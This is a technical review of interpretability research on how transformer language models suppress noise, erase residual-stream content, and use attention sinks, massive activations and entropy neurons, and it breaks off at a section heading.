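A language model's true features are unknown, so the study used three kinds of candidate directions. The first kind was contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations on paired texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These 33 directions covered concepts including gender, wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The other two kinds came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers.

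### The response exponent

The main measurement compares two candidate directions with mixtures of the two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a disturbance $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\left(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\right)$$

where the $f_i$ are the special directions, the weights $w_i$ describe how sensitive the model is to each, and $F$ is some function that turns the sum into a response. The exponent $p$ determines how mixtures compare with pure directions. If the model is equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions, an equal mixture has only $1/\sqrt{2}$ of its length along each. It therefore has to be larger than a pure disturbance by a factor of

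$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

to break the plateau. For $p = 2$ the factor is 1, so the mixture has the same effect as either pure direction. As $p$ increases, the factor approaches 1.41, at which point the mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its two parts would do so alone.

With $p = 2$, the model cannot be selectively sensitive to more directions than it has dimensions, because the sum becomes a quadratic form, $v^\top A v$, and the matrix $A$ has at most one nonzero eigenvalue per dimension. In a plane, the response has only one peak per half-turn as $v$ rotates (or none, if it is the same in all directions), so three features in the plane can't each have their own peak. In general, either the response is equal in all directions or some mixtures of the most sensitive features have more effect than the least sensitive feature.

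An exponent above 2 removes this limit but doesn't guarantee that features are favoured. For example, with three equally weighted features at 120° in a plane, an exponent of 3 still puts the peaks halfway between the features. The argument works better in high-dimensional spaces, where most features are nearly perpendicular.

Results for Gemma-2-9B are below. The last column is calculated from the median exponent with the formula above.

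| Directions | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra size needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | −0.5% |

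The lower three rows are controls. The most informative control uses random differences, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim constructed like the contrastive directions but from randomly paired texts. Both kinds of direction come from differences between real activations, so the higher exponent for contrastive directions seems to depend on the concept that the paired texts share.

The effect is small but consistent. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models, several layers and three measures of the response. It also stayed in this range when the disturbance was added to the activation instead of rotating it. Gradually turning the contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the median exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

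The true exponent could well be higher, because the candidates only approximate the features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 along the true directions. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

This matters because an exponent of 2.3 would provide little protection against noise. Taken literally, with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many equally weighted features in random directions, the formula gives a sum of about 4.2 for a disturbance of length 1 along one feature. Small overlaps with all the other features contribute 3.2 of that. A random disturbance of the same length gives 3.2, so it would need to be only about 12% larger than the one along a feature to break the plateau, compared with about 71% for an exponent of 3. The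 fitting method also assumes that these overlaps are negligible. If they aren't, they pull the measured exponent towards 2.

### Could something else produce the same response?

Saturation of the overall response cannot explain an exponent above 2, because the method compares disturbances that produce the same response, so the exponent does not depend on the shape of $F$. Random directions also have plateaus, and their exponent is about 2.

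Saturation or thresholding along individual directions, however, can raise the exponent above 2. For example, if separate neurons respond to wealth and to gender, each with its own threshold, a mixture has to push one of them past its threshold. An ordinary ReLU with a negative bias could do this. The toy network that produced exponents above 3 works similarly, because it cubes the tanh of each neuron's input, and the resulting function is nearly flat around zero. Such neurons filter out noise, but the exponent doesn't show whether the model has components specifically for that purpose or whether the filtering is a by-product of the computation, as it is when a circuit has a negative bias.

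Normalisation is an unlikely explanation. The experiment keeps the length of the disturbed activation constant, and dividing a vector by its length does not favour any direction. The learned scales in normalisation layers treat dimensions differently, but this scaling is linear and on its own leaves the exponent at 2.

The choice of directions is a bigger concern, especially for MELBO. MELBO selects directions that the model is sensitive to, so their mixtures may be less effective only because the search has already found local peaks. The interval for MELBO also barely excludes 2. The contrastive directions were not selected for sensitivity, so they are better evidence. But there are only 33 of them, and the same directions recur many times across the 318 pairs in the analysis. The confidence intervals account for this by resampling directions instead of pairs.

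Another problem is that mixing two features differs from interference, which consists of small contributions from a great many features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma towards both poverty and femininity, it wrote about a homeless woman, which is a sensible combination. The experiment therefore relies on the formula to extrapolate from two-way mixtures to the noise that error correction would have to remove.

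Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss other interpretations. Normal activations may lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the model may push disturbed activations back towards it without treating features as fixed directions. Plateaus might also reflect general learned robustness. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with the highest exponent found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. So a high exponent is not enough to identify a feature, let alone a circuit that protects one.

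The results make it fairly plausible that language models suppress some disturbances more than others in a way that depends on features. They don't locate a correcting circuit, because the experiment disturbs layer 2 and measures the result near the end of the model, and any of the dozens of layers in between could be responsible. The suppression is probably spread over many layers, since plateaus become more pronounced as the number of intervening layers increases. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the loss would rise without the suppression, because that would require removing it while leaving the rest of the computation intact.

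## Do some components erase information to free room in the residual stream?

A component that frees room in the residual stream looks much like one that corrects an error, because each writes the negative of something already there. Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some components manage memory, based on two patterns in the weights of trained models. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they should reduce whatever they detect. Some attention heads attended mostly to the current token, and the matrix that turns what they read into what they write had large negative eigenvalues, so they reverse some of the directions they read. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that such components might delete information only in certain cases, which would make the deletion part of a specific computation.

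"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" bases its argument that room is scarce on the number of neurons. But it also reports that in large models, the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a fairly small share of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of them free for the layers in between. So it isn't obvious that a trained model runs out of room.

### What it takes to free room

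Janiak and colleagues define erasure in three steps: writing, reading and removal. The explanation that erasure frees room requires a fourth step, in which a later component writes something else in the freed direction.

Theorists have designed transformers that go through all four. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, so each repetition has to store new values in the same place. One layer reads the stored vector $\phi$ and writes $-\phi$, while a parallel layer writes the new vector $\psi$:

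$$\phi + (-\phi) + \psi = \psi$$

Other designs, such as the constructions in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), never erase anything. Their layers set each entry of the residual stream exactly once, and every later layer can read everything that earlier layers have written. A transformer needs to erase information to free room only if it would otherwise run out of space to write.

### One head and its six erasers

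The most detailed evidence of erasure comes from GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of one component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio:

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if $a$ contains all of $b$ and 0 if $a$ is orthogonal to $b$. It is −1 if $a$ is the output of an eraser that removes $b$ completely.

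They ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data and compared the stream at each stage with the output of every head and MLP. The clearest result was for L0H2, head 2 in the first layer (layers and heads are numbered from zero). The projection ratio rose to about 1 when this head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and fell close to 0 at the attention heads of layer 2.

To find out which components were responsible, they calculated the projection ratio between each later component's output and L0H2's. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently produced output that opposed L0H2's. The ratio for their combined output had a median of −0.907, so the heads typically removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written. In the middle half of cases, the ratio ranged from −1.128 to −0.700, which means the heads sometimes removed slightly too much and sometimes left almost a third.

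Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2's output or would have written the same vectors regardless. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what content the six heads move, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. With this change, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained after the attention heads of layer 2, compared with 0.12 in the intact model. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output and writing its negative.

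Erasure can mislead analysts who use direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect on each token's logit, or score. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at each position in 30 samples. They compared L0H2's apparent effect on the gap between the two logits with the effect of the six heads' response to L0H2. These effects were strongly anticorrelated (−0.70), and the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on average.

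They also wrote four prompts to show how wrong an attribution can be. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". According to the attribution, L0H2 contributed noticeably to this choice. But feeding unrelated text to L0H2 alone hardly changed its attribution, so the head was pushing towards "bottom" regardless of the text. The same was true for the other three prompts. For four other heads with large attributions, unrelated text changed their contributions drastically, as expected.

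### Does removing a constant free any room?

This last result weakens the capacity explanation. If L0H2 writes almost the same vector on every input, the vector carries almost no information, and removing it frees almost no room. Later components can subtract a constant, as with the stale vector in the earlier example, and another component can still use the same direction for a feature that varies.

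However, the evidence that L0H2's output is constant is limited. The test with unrelated text covered only four directions, one for each pair of competing tokens. Janiak and colleagues had also chosen the predicted tokens because their directions consistently aligned with the head's output. The head's output in other directions may depend on the text.

The projection ratio can't answer this question because it weights each part of the output by its squared length. For example, the output might have a constant part of length 10 and a perpendicular varying part of length 1.

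| What the erasers remove | What remains | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both parts | 1 |
| The varying part | The constant part | 0.99 |
| The constant part | The varying part | 0.01 |
| Both parts | Nothing | 0 |

The ratio would fall to 0.01 even if all the information were still there. Subtracting the head's average output before calculating the ratio would have been more informative.

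If the output is mostly constant, it is also less surprising that six heads help remove it. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if every position holds the same vector $c$, the head picks up exactly $c$ no matter where it attends. Each of the six heads then only has to turn $c$ into about $-0.15c$, and it can move other information at the same time, so none of them would have to specialise in erasure.

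A network might also remove a constant for other reasons. A vector that points towards "bottom" and "Church" raises the scores of those words everywhere unless something offsets it. A bias could offset it, but training may adjust the weights of six heads just as readily. A constant also affects normalisation, because it lengthens the stream. If the constant and the varying content are perpendicular and each has length 10, the stream has length 14.1, and every later reading of the varying content is 29% smaller than without the constant. Removing the constant would then regulate the scale of other components' inputs.

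The pair could also be a by-product, like the two position signals that cancelled at the input of a code feature in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model. Evidence that components in between use L0H2's output before the six heads remove it would count against this. Janiak and colleagues did not test for such use, although it is the second step in their own definition. They studied one head in one small model and say further work is needed to determine how far the result generalises.

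### Neurons that write against the current token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found possible erasure on a much larger scale. They searched Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of the network.

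More than 80% of the token-detecting neurons suppressed the tokens that triggered them. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model activates on forms of "weather". It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the models explicitly remove the current token's identity, whereas an older view held that it gradually gets buried under updates useful for predicting the next token.

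The neurons may simply be lowering the probability of a wrong token. OPT models, like GPT-2, use the same matrix to look up a token's initial vector and to score it as a possible next token. Unless something removes the initial vector from the stream, it raises the score of the token just read, because the dot product of a vector with itself is positive. Since "weather" rarely follows "weather", the model has to lower this score. Doing so reduces the loss directly and would be just as useful if the stream had unlimited room. Some attention heads similarly suppress predictions that earlier components made by copying tokens from the text.

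The measurements fit this explanation at least as well as the capacity explanation. Voita and colleagues judged each neuron by how its output weights affect the scores of vocabulary tokens. They did not measure how much of the current token's identity remained in the residual stream, or whether another component later used the direction.

They also found less competition for room than a simple count of neurons suggests. In some early layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead, meaning they never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. With four neurons per dimension, that leaves at most 1.2 active neurons per dimension in such a layer. Attention heads also write to the stream, and the second half of the network had almost no dead neurons, but the token-detecting neurons were in the first half, where the dead neurons were.

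### Words that replace their tokens

A token's identity sometimes becomes unreadable soon after the model processes it. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For each layer, they trained separate probes to identify the current token, each of the three previous tokens and the next token.

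Within the first few layers, the probes became much worse at identifying both the current and the preceding tokens at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars". The same happened at the end of words that span several tokens, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Other tokens did not show this effect, including earlier tokens in a name, such as "Star".

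Feucht and colleagues interpret the loss of token information as a trace of the process that combines tokens into words. This process could free room, since one representation of "northeastern" probably takes up less room than four representations of its pieces. But it would be useful even if room were unlimited, because the model must combine the tokens to work out what the word means. A later component that responds to the pronoun "he" could also misfire on "northeastern" if the ordinary meaning of its "he" token stayed in the stream. A general mechanism for clearing old tokens should affect ordinary words too, but the probes found no such effect.

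A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Any representation of the word "northeastern" determines which tokens make up the word, so the model may have stored the same information in a different form that a probe trained on all kinds of text can't read.

The link between this loss and words is also weaker in Llama-3-8B, the newer model. Feucht and colleagues used the drop in the probes' confidence between layers 1 and 9 to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the models treat as units. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences recovered for Llama-2-7B, but only 5% of the roughly 900 recovered for Llama-3-8B. The other sequences included some longer units, such as "gold medalists", and stretches of text that are harder to explain.

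### Suppression in the last layers

Many neurons near the end of a network strongly lower the scores of a few tokens and hardly affect the rest. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that these suppression neurons were most common in the final layers of every GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model they examined. They call this last stage residual sharpening and suggest that it removes obsolete features that would add noise to the prediction. They leave open whether the neurons delete features, lower the scores of wrong tokens or adjust the model's confidence.

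Freeing room is an unlikely purpose for neurons this late in the network. After the last layer, nothing writes to the stream and only the unembedding reads it, so nothing can reuse a direction cleared there. Deleting an old feature in the last layer can only help directly, by improving the scores. A few layers earlier, later components could reuse a cleared direction, but few of them remain.

One experiment suggests that suppression neurons help choose between tokens. Lad and colleagues trained probes on individual neurons' activations to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. In some Pythia models, the predictions became less certain in the final layers, which fits the idea that suppression neurons sometimes limit confidence.

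Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what neurons write with what they detect. They examined 12 recent models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. Neurons in these models are gated, which means that each has two sets of input weights. Given the normalised stream $x$, a neuron in most of these models adds

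$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream. Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU that is slightly negative for small negative inputs. A neuron writes against what it detects if $w_{\text{out}}$ points roughly opposite to $w_{\text{in}}$, with a cosine similarity below −0.5. Gerstner and Schütze call it a depletion neuron if the gate also reads along that direction and a conditional depletion neuron if the gate reads an unrelated one.

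A conditional depletion neuron erases content much better than a depletion neuron does. Let $s$ be the strength of the content along $w_{\text{in}}$, and suppose $w_{\text{out}}$ is exactly $-w_{\text{in}}$, with both of length 1. In a conditional depletion neuron, the gate reads something else, so if Swish gives 0.9, the neuron removes $0.9s$, or 90% of the content at any strength. In a depletion neuron, the gate reads the same direction, so the neuron removes $s \cdot \text{Swish}(s)$. It removes 0.73 when $s$ is 1, but 3.52 when $s$ is 2, which is far more than is there. Smaller weights would prevent this overshoot but leave most of the weaker content in place. A single depletion neuron is therefore better suited to reducing strong peaks than to clearing a direction.

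Conditional depletion neurons are numerous in the later middle layers of some models, where subsequent layers could still use any room they free. Plain depletion neurons are mostly in the last few layers. Both types are less common than neurons that strengthen what they detect. In Llama-3.2-3B, a fairly typical model, about a quarter of all neurons write along one of the directions they read, either strengthening or weakening it. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which add to the content along $w_{\text{in}}$ when the gate is open.

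Hardly any neurons write exactly the opposite of what they read. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights rarely goes below about −0.8. At −0.8, a neuron that removes a vector of length 1 also writes a perpendicular vector of length 0.75, so it adds almost as much content as it erases. The neuron's purpose might be to write this new content, with the removal as a side effect.

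The clearest example of a depletion neuron is in the last MLP of OLMo-7B and concerns the word "again". It has three different effects:

- It often lowers the score of "again" where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", which probably prevents the model from confusing similar words.
- On some unrelated text, the stream points away from "again" and the neuron pushes it back. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the unwanted content comes from overlapping features, in which case the neuron is correcting interference.
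- Where "again" is a plausible continuation, such as after "once", the neuron slightly raises its score.

None of these effects frees room, and the third is the opposite of erasure. The directions of a neuron's weights therefore don't determine its role. Gerstner and Schütze had planned but not yet run ablations to test what depletion neurons contribute.

Depletion neurons appear in late layers in some models, but in GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate gate, they appear mostly in early layers, where freed room would be more useful. The token-suppressing neurons in OPT are also in early layers, so the difference may come from the type of neuron.

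### Layers that write against the stream

The combined output of a whole layer can also oppose the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it reads. They interpret a value near zero as new content, a positive value as strengthening and a negative value as erasure. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. The similarity was mostly positive in a short initial phase, tended to be negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and abruptly turned positive around the middle.

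*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same sequence in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how far through each model the similarity changed from negative to positive for everyday reasoning questions and school maths.

| Model | Layers | Everyday reasoning | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% |
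| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 58% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 69% | 73% |

The timing fits the capacity explanation better here than for suppression neurons, because dozens of later layers could reuse the freed space. But a negative similarity is weak evidence that a layer erases information. Csordás and colleagues point out that this interpretation may not hold for features in superposition, and that the measure misses new content that a layer adds while erasing old content.

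The second problem can be large. Suppose a layer's output is 30% as long as the stream and has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with it. The output shortens the stream along its current direction by 3% but adds perpendicular content almost 30% as long as the stream, so the stream as a whole becomes 1.5% longer. By this measure the layer erases, although it adds far more than it removes. Csordás and colleagues also found that the stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly with depth.

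A vector that is the same on every input could also produce a negative similarity, as it could produce a low projection ratio in GELU-4L. If much of the stream's length comes from such a vector, a layer that shrinks it will appear to erase information without removing any. The measure also does not show which features lose strength.

Another experiment gives some evidence against a general mechanism for clearing stale content. Csordás and colleagues replaced the stream at a single token with an uninformative average and measured how much the model's answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, this affected the answer until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and had very little effect afterwards. Much of what the stream holds at these positions is therefore stale for the answer in the second half. If layers removed content because it was stale, we would expect them to write against the stream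 more after the middle. In the 70-billion-parameter model and the Qwen models, they mostly strengthen it there instead. However, some of the content may still help predict the token right after each position.

The shift is easier to explain as a change from building features to refining a prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected the processing of later tokens, but did affect the prediction at the current token. Intermediate predictions in that half also moved steadily towards the final one. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern at every model size. On this explanation, the opposing writes in the first half could remove early interpretations that the context has ruled out, which would be useful regardless of how much room the residual stream had.

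Measurements of the whole stream also suggest that layers mostly build on earlier content. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how quickly the stream's states become dissimilar as the distance between layers grows. They compared 16 language models with a theoretical case in which every layer writes in a new, perpendicular direction. In 15 of the models, the states stayed more similar than in that case, largely because the layers' outputs were correlated. Widespread replacement of old content should have made distant states less similar. But a few erasing heads or neurons would hardly affect such a broad measure.

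### Has anyone shown that a network reuses the room?

Nobody seems to have shown that a trained language model reuses the room freed by erasure. The studies of L0H2, token suppression and depletion neurons show only the removal. Demonstrating reuse would require finding a later component that writes varying content in the cleared direction, and showing that this content becomes harder to read when the erasing component is missing. The evidence would be stronger if erasing the old vector by hand then made the content easier to read again.

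Layer-swapping experiments provide some indirect evidence against one form of reuse, in which one layer clears a direction and the next writes new content there. Swapping those two layers would make the eraser run last, so it would probably remove some of the new content as well. Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Except when the swap involved the first layer, or the last layer in Pythia, this did surprisingly little damage, and less than deleting a layer. Reuse by the next layer is therefore unlikely to be both common and important. The experiment provides little evidence about reuse several layers later.

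The small sorting networks in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* mostly carried stale attention output without clearing it. Subtracting the first MLP's output just before the final readout, after the second layer had read it, showed that the prediction in some networks still depended on that output. Content can therefore still be needed after several components have read it, and erasing it too early would do harm.

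Reuse should be easiest to find in looped language models, which run the same layers several times and so write to the same directions repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four such models. In three, the residual stream's states soon settled into a cycle that repeated with every loop, so old content did not simply pile up.

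The architecture may cause much of the clearing in these models. At the start of each loop, all three combine the current state with the original input. The fourth model has no such step, and its states kept drifting. In some looped models, including one of the three, the combining step multiplies the old state by a learned matrix. Blayney and colleagues measured this matrix in three ordinary language models that others had converted into looped ones, and its largest eigenvalue had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52. Content that the layers don't write again therefore shrinks by about half per loop in the long run. Blayney and colleagues did not look for heads or neurons that erase, so it is unclear whether the layers also contribute to the clearing.

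## Are attention sinks, confidence neurons and backup heads forms of housekeeping?

A component can help other components without freeing any room in the residual stream. It might keep a head's output small when there is nothing relevant to copy, limit the confidence of the final prediction, or take over when another component fails. Researchers have described mechanisms that appear to do each of these things, and understand some of them better than any case of erasure. But some of these mechanisms only look like housekeeping, because they lower the loss by acting directly on the prediction.

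### Heads that attend to the first token

At each position, an attention head computes a score $s_j$ for every position $j$ up to the current one. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $a_j$. The head then writes a weighted sum of value vectors $v_j$, which hold what it would copy from each position:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. If it spread its attention evenly, it would write the average of the value vectors, which generally isn't zero. Many heads instead put nearly all their attention on the first token when there is nothing relevant to copy. Researchers call this an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends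 to it writes very little.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special marker that opens the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

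Attention sinks are very common in large models. The last column of the table below shows the share of heads that put at least 80% of their attention on the opening marker, averaged over each text.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

Barbero and colleagues trained small models with about 120 million parameters. In models that had always seen the marker at the start of the text during training, leaving it out eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as the sink and reached about the same loss, 2.70. The jump to 7.56 shows that a trained model depends on the sink it has learned, but not that a model needs a sink to reach a loss of 2.69, because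 training might have produced another arrangement that works equally well.

### How massive activations create a sink

A sink needs a high attention score for almost any text. If 1,000 other tokens each have a score of 0, the first token needs a score of $\ln 19{,}000$, or about 9.9, to receive 95% of the attention. Most language models seem to achieve this with massive activations, a few entries of the residual stream that grow several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They occur at the first token and at some delimiters, such as full stops.

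*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the second layer's MLP. They then stay in the residual stream through almost the whole network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer.

Attention heads and MLPs read a normalised copy of the residual stream. Massive activations make up almost all of the stream's norm at the positions where they occur, so normalisation shrinks everything else there to nearly zero. This makes the normalised vectors at these positions almost identical, whatever the tokens are. A head can learn to give this shared vector a high score by default, and the vector then works like a learned constant.

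The first token is particularly suitable because it can attend only to itself. Each attention layer therefore applies a fixed linear map to it, regardless of the rest of the text. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Near the end of the network, one or a few attention layers or MLPs remove the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This is erasure on a larger scale than anything in GELU-4L, but removing a nearly constant vector again frees almost no room. The final normalisation better explains the removal. If the content needed for a prediction has length 50 and the massive activations have length 2,000, normalisation makes this content 40 times smaller than it would be without them, so the model could hardly use it to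 predict the token after a full stop.

### Giving heads an explicit off switch

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues proposed gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by gates that the model computes from the current residual stream. Gates close to zero switch the head off, so the head no longer needs a sink to do this.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea, along with many other changes, by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table shows some of their results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

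| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate for each channel, computed from the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate for each channel, the same on every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
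| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The gates that depend on the stream nearly eliminate sinks, but the fixed gates hardly affect them. This supports the view that a sink switches a head off on some inputs but not others. Models trained with a more direct way to do this used it instead, and they predicted about as well.

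The results also show that sinks and massive activations are distinct. Replacing normalisation with a function that limits each entry of the stream separately made massive activations far smaller but sinks more common. Counting the loss only at late positions had the opposite effect. Massive activations are therefore only one way to form a sink, and Sun and colleagues regard them as an artefact of how current transformers apply normalisation.

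Much of the size of massive activations seems to serve no purpose. Without weight decay they became three times as large, while predictions got slightly worse and sinks became less common. Once they dominate the normalised vector, making them larger hardly changes the input to an attention head. In this case, weight decay limits how far a structure grows beyond its useful size.

Attention sinks themselves take up capacity. When Sun and colleagues divided the same total attention width into 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, 11% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% when they used 32 heads of 128 dimensions. Their explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink separate from ordinary tokens.

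### Do sinks protect tokens from being averaged together?

Barbero and colleagues argue that switching heads off also keeps the network from mixing information between tokens too much. As a simplified example, suppose every layer replaces 5% of each token's vector with the average over all tokens. After 80 layers, 1.7% of the original differences between tokens remain, compared with 45% if each layer replaces 1%. Real transformers also have residual connections and MLPs that can preserve or recreate differences, but deeper networks should still need to limit mixing more than shallower ones.

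Their mathematical argument uses an upper bound on how much changing one token can affect another. The bound adds up the products of attention weights along every route between the two tokens, so attention that goes to a sink isn't available to these routes. But lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the effect, and the derivation leaves out how changing the token alters the attention weights.

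An experiment on Gemma 7B gives more direct support. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the network. The change affected the representations much more when they left out the opening marker. But this model had presumably learned to rely on the marker, so leaving it out may have disrupted much more than the mixing.

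The evidence on whether sinks depend on context length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more in models trained on longer texts. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, 42% of heads had a sink even when training texts were at most 256 tokens long. Sinks became rare when the loss counted only late positions, where there is the most text to mix. If sinks mainly prevented mixing over long texts, they should have been most common in these models.

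Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help heads concentrate on nearby text when distant text isn't useful. This is compatible with the explanation that sinks reduce mixing, since ignoring distant tokens also reduces it. But the late-position result makes it unlikely that sinks exist mainly to protect against mixing over long contexts.

In either case, the benefit is indirect. The sink supplies no information about the next token, but a head that attends to it writes little to the residual stream and so avoids adding irrelevant content that could disturb later components. This makes sinks a good candidate for regulation, although the experiments don't measure how much higher the loss would be if heads had no way to switch off.

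### Neurons that change only the confidence

Normalisation also lets a neuron change the prediction without favouring any token. Stolfo and colleagues studied such neurons in 2024, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons are called entropy neurons because they affect how widely the model spreads probability over next tokens. They have unusually large weights, but they write mostly in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores.

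Let $r$ be the final residual stream without the neuron's output, and let $n$ be that output. Suppose that $n$ is perpendicular to $r$ and that the unembedding ignores it completely. Leaving out details such as biases, adding $n$ changes every logit by the same factor:

$$\text{logits with the neuron} = \frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + \|n\|^2}} \times \text{logits without it}$$

If $r$ has length 10 and $n$ has length 7.5, the factor is 0.8. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 3. The neuron reduces the difference to 2.4, which lowers the favourite's probability from 95.3% to 91.7%. The loss rises by 0.04 if the favourite is correct and falls by 0.56 if it is wrong. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss whenever the favourite is wrong more than 6.4% of the time, although it never changes which token ranks first.

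Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it keeps the normalising factor constant. An ablation reveals the effect only if the experimenter recalculates the normalising factor. Stolfo and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement and found that these neurons act mainly through the final normalisation.

Whether the neuron's benefit counts as direct depends partly on the definition. Like the eraser in the first section, the neuron has a total effect but almost no direct effect when the direct effect is measured with the normalising factor held constant. But it doesn't need to act through any later head or neuron, because it can affect the output through the normalisation just before the unembedding. It regulates the output whether or not the residual stream is short of room.

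By the same arithmetic, stale content left in the residual stream at the end lowers the model's confidence, even when it has no direct effect on the logits. Removing it late in the network could therefore help by restoring confidence, without correcting any feature or freeing room for later use.

Entropy neurons may do more than this. In 2025, Tighidet and colleagues reported that these neurons suppress copying from the context in several language models. Scaling all logits equally can't change which token is most likely, so if removing the neurons changes the most likely token, they must also affect the prediction in some other way.

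### A head that opposes copying

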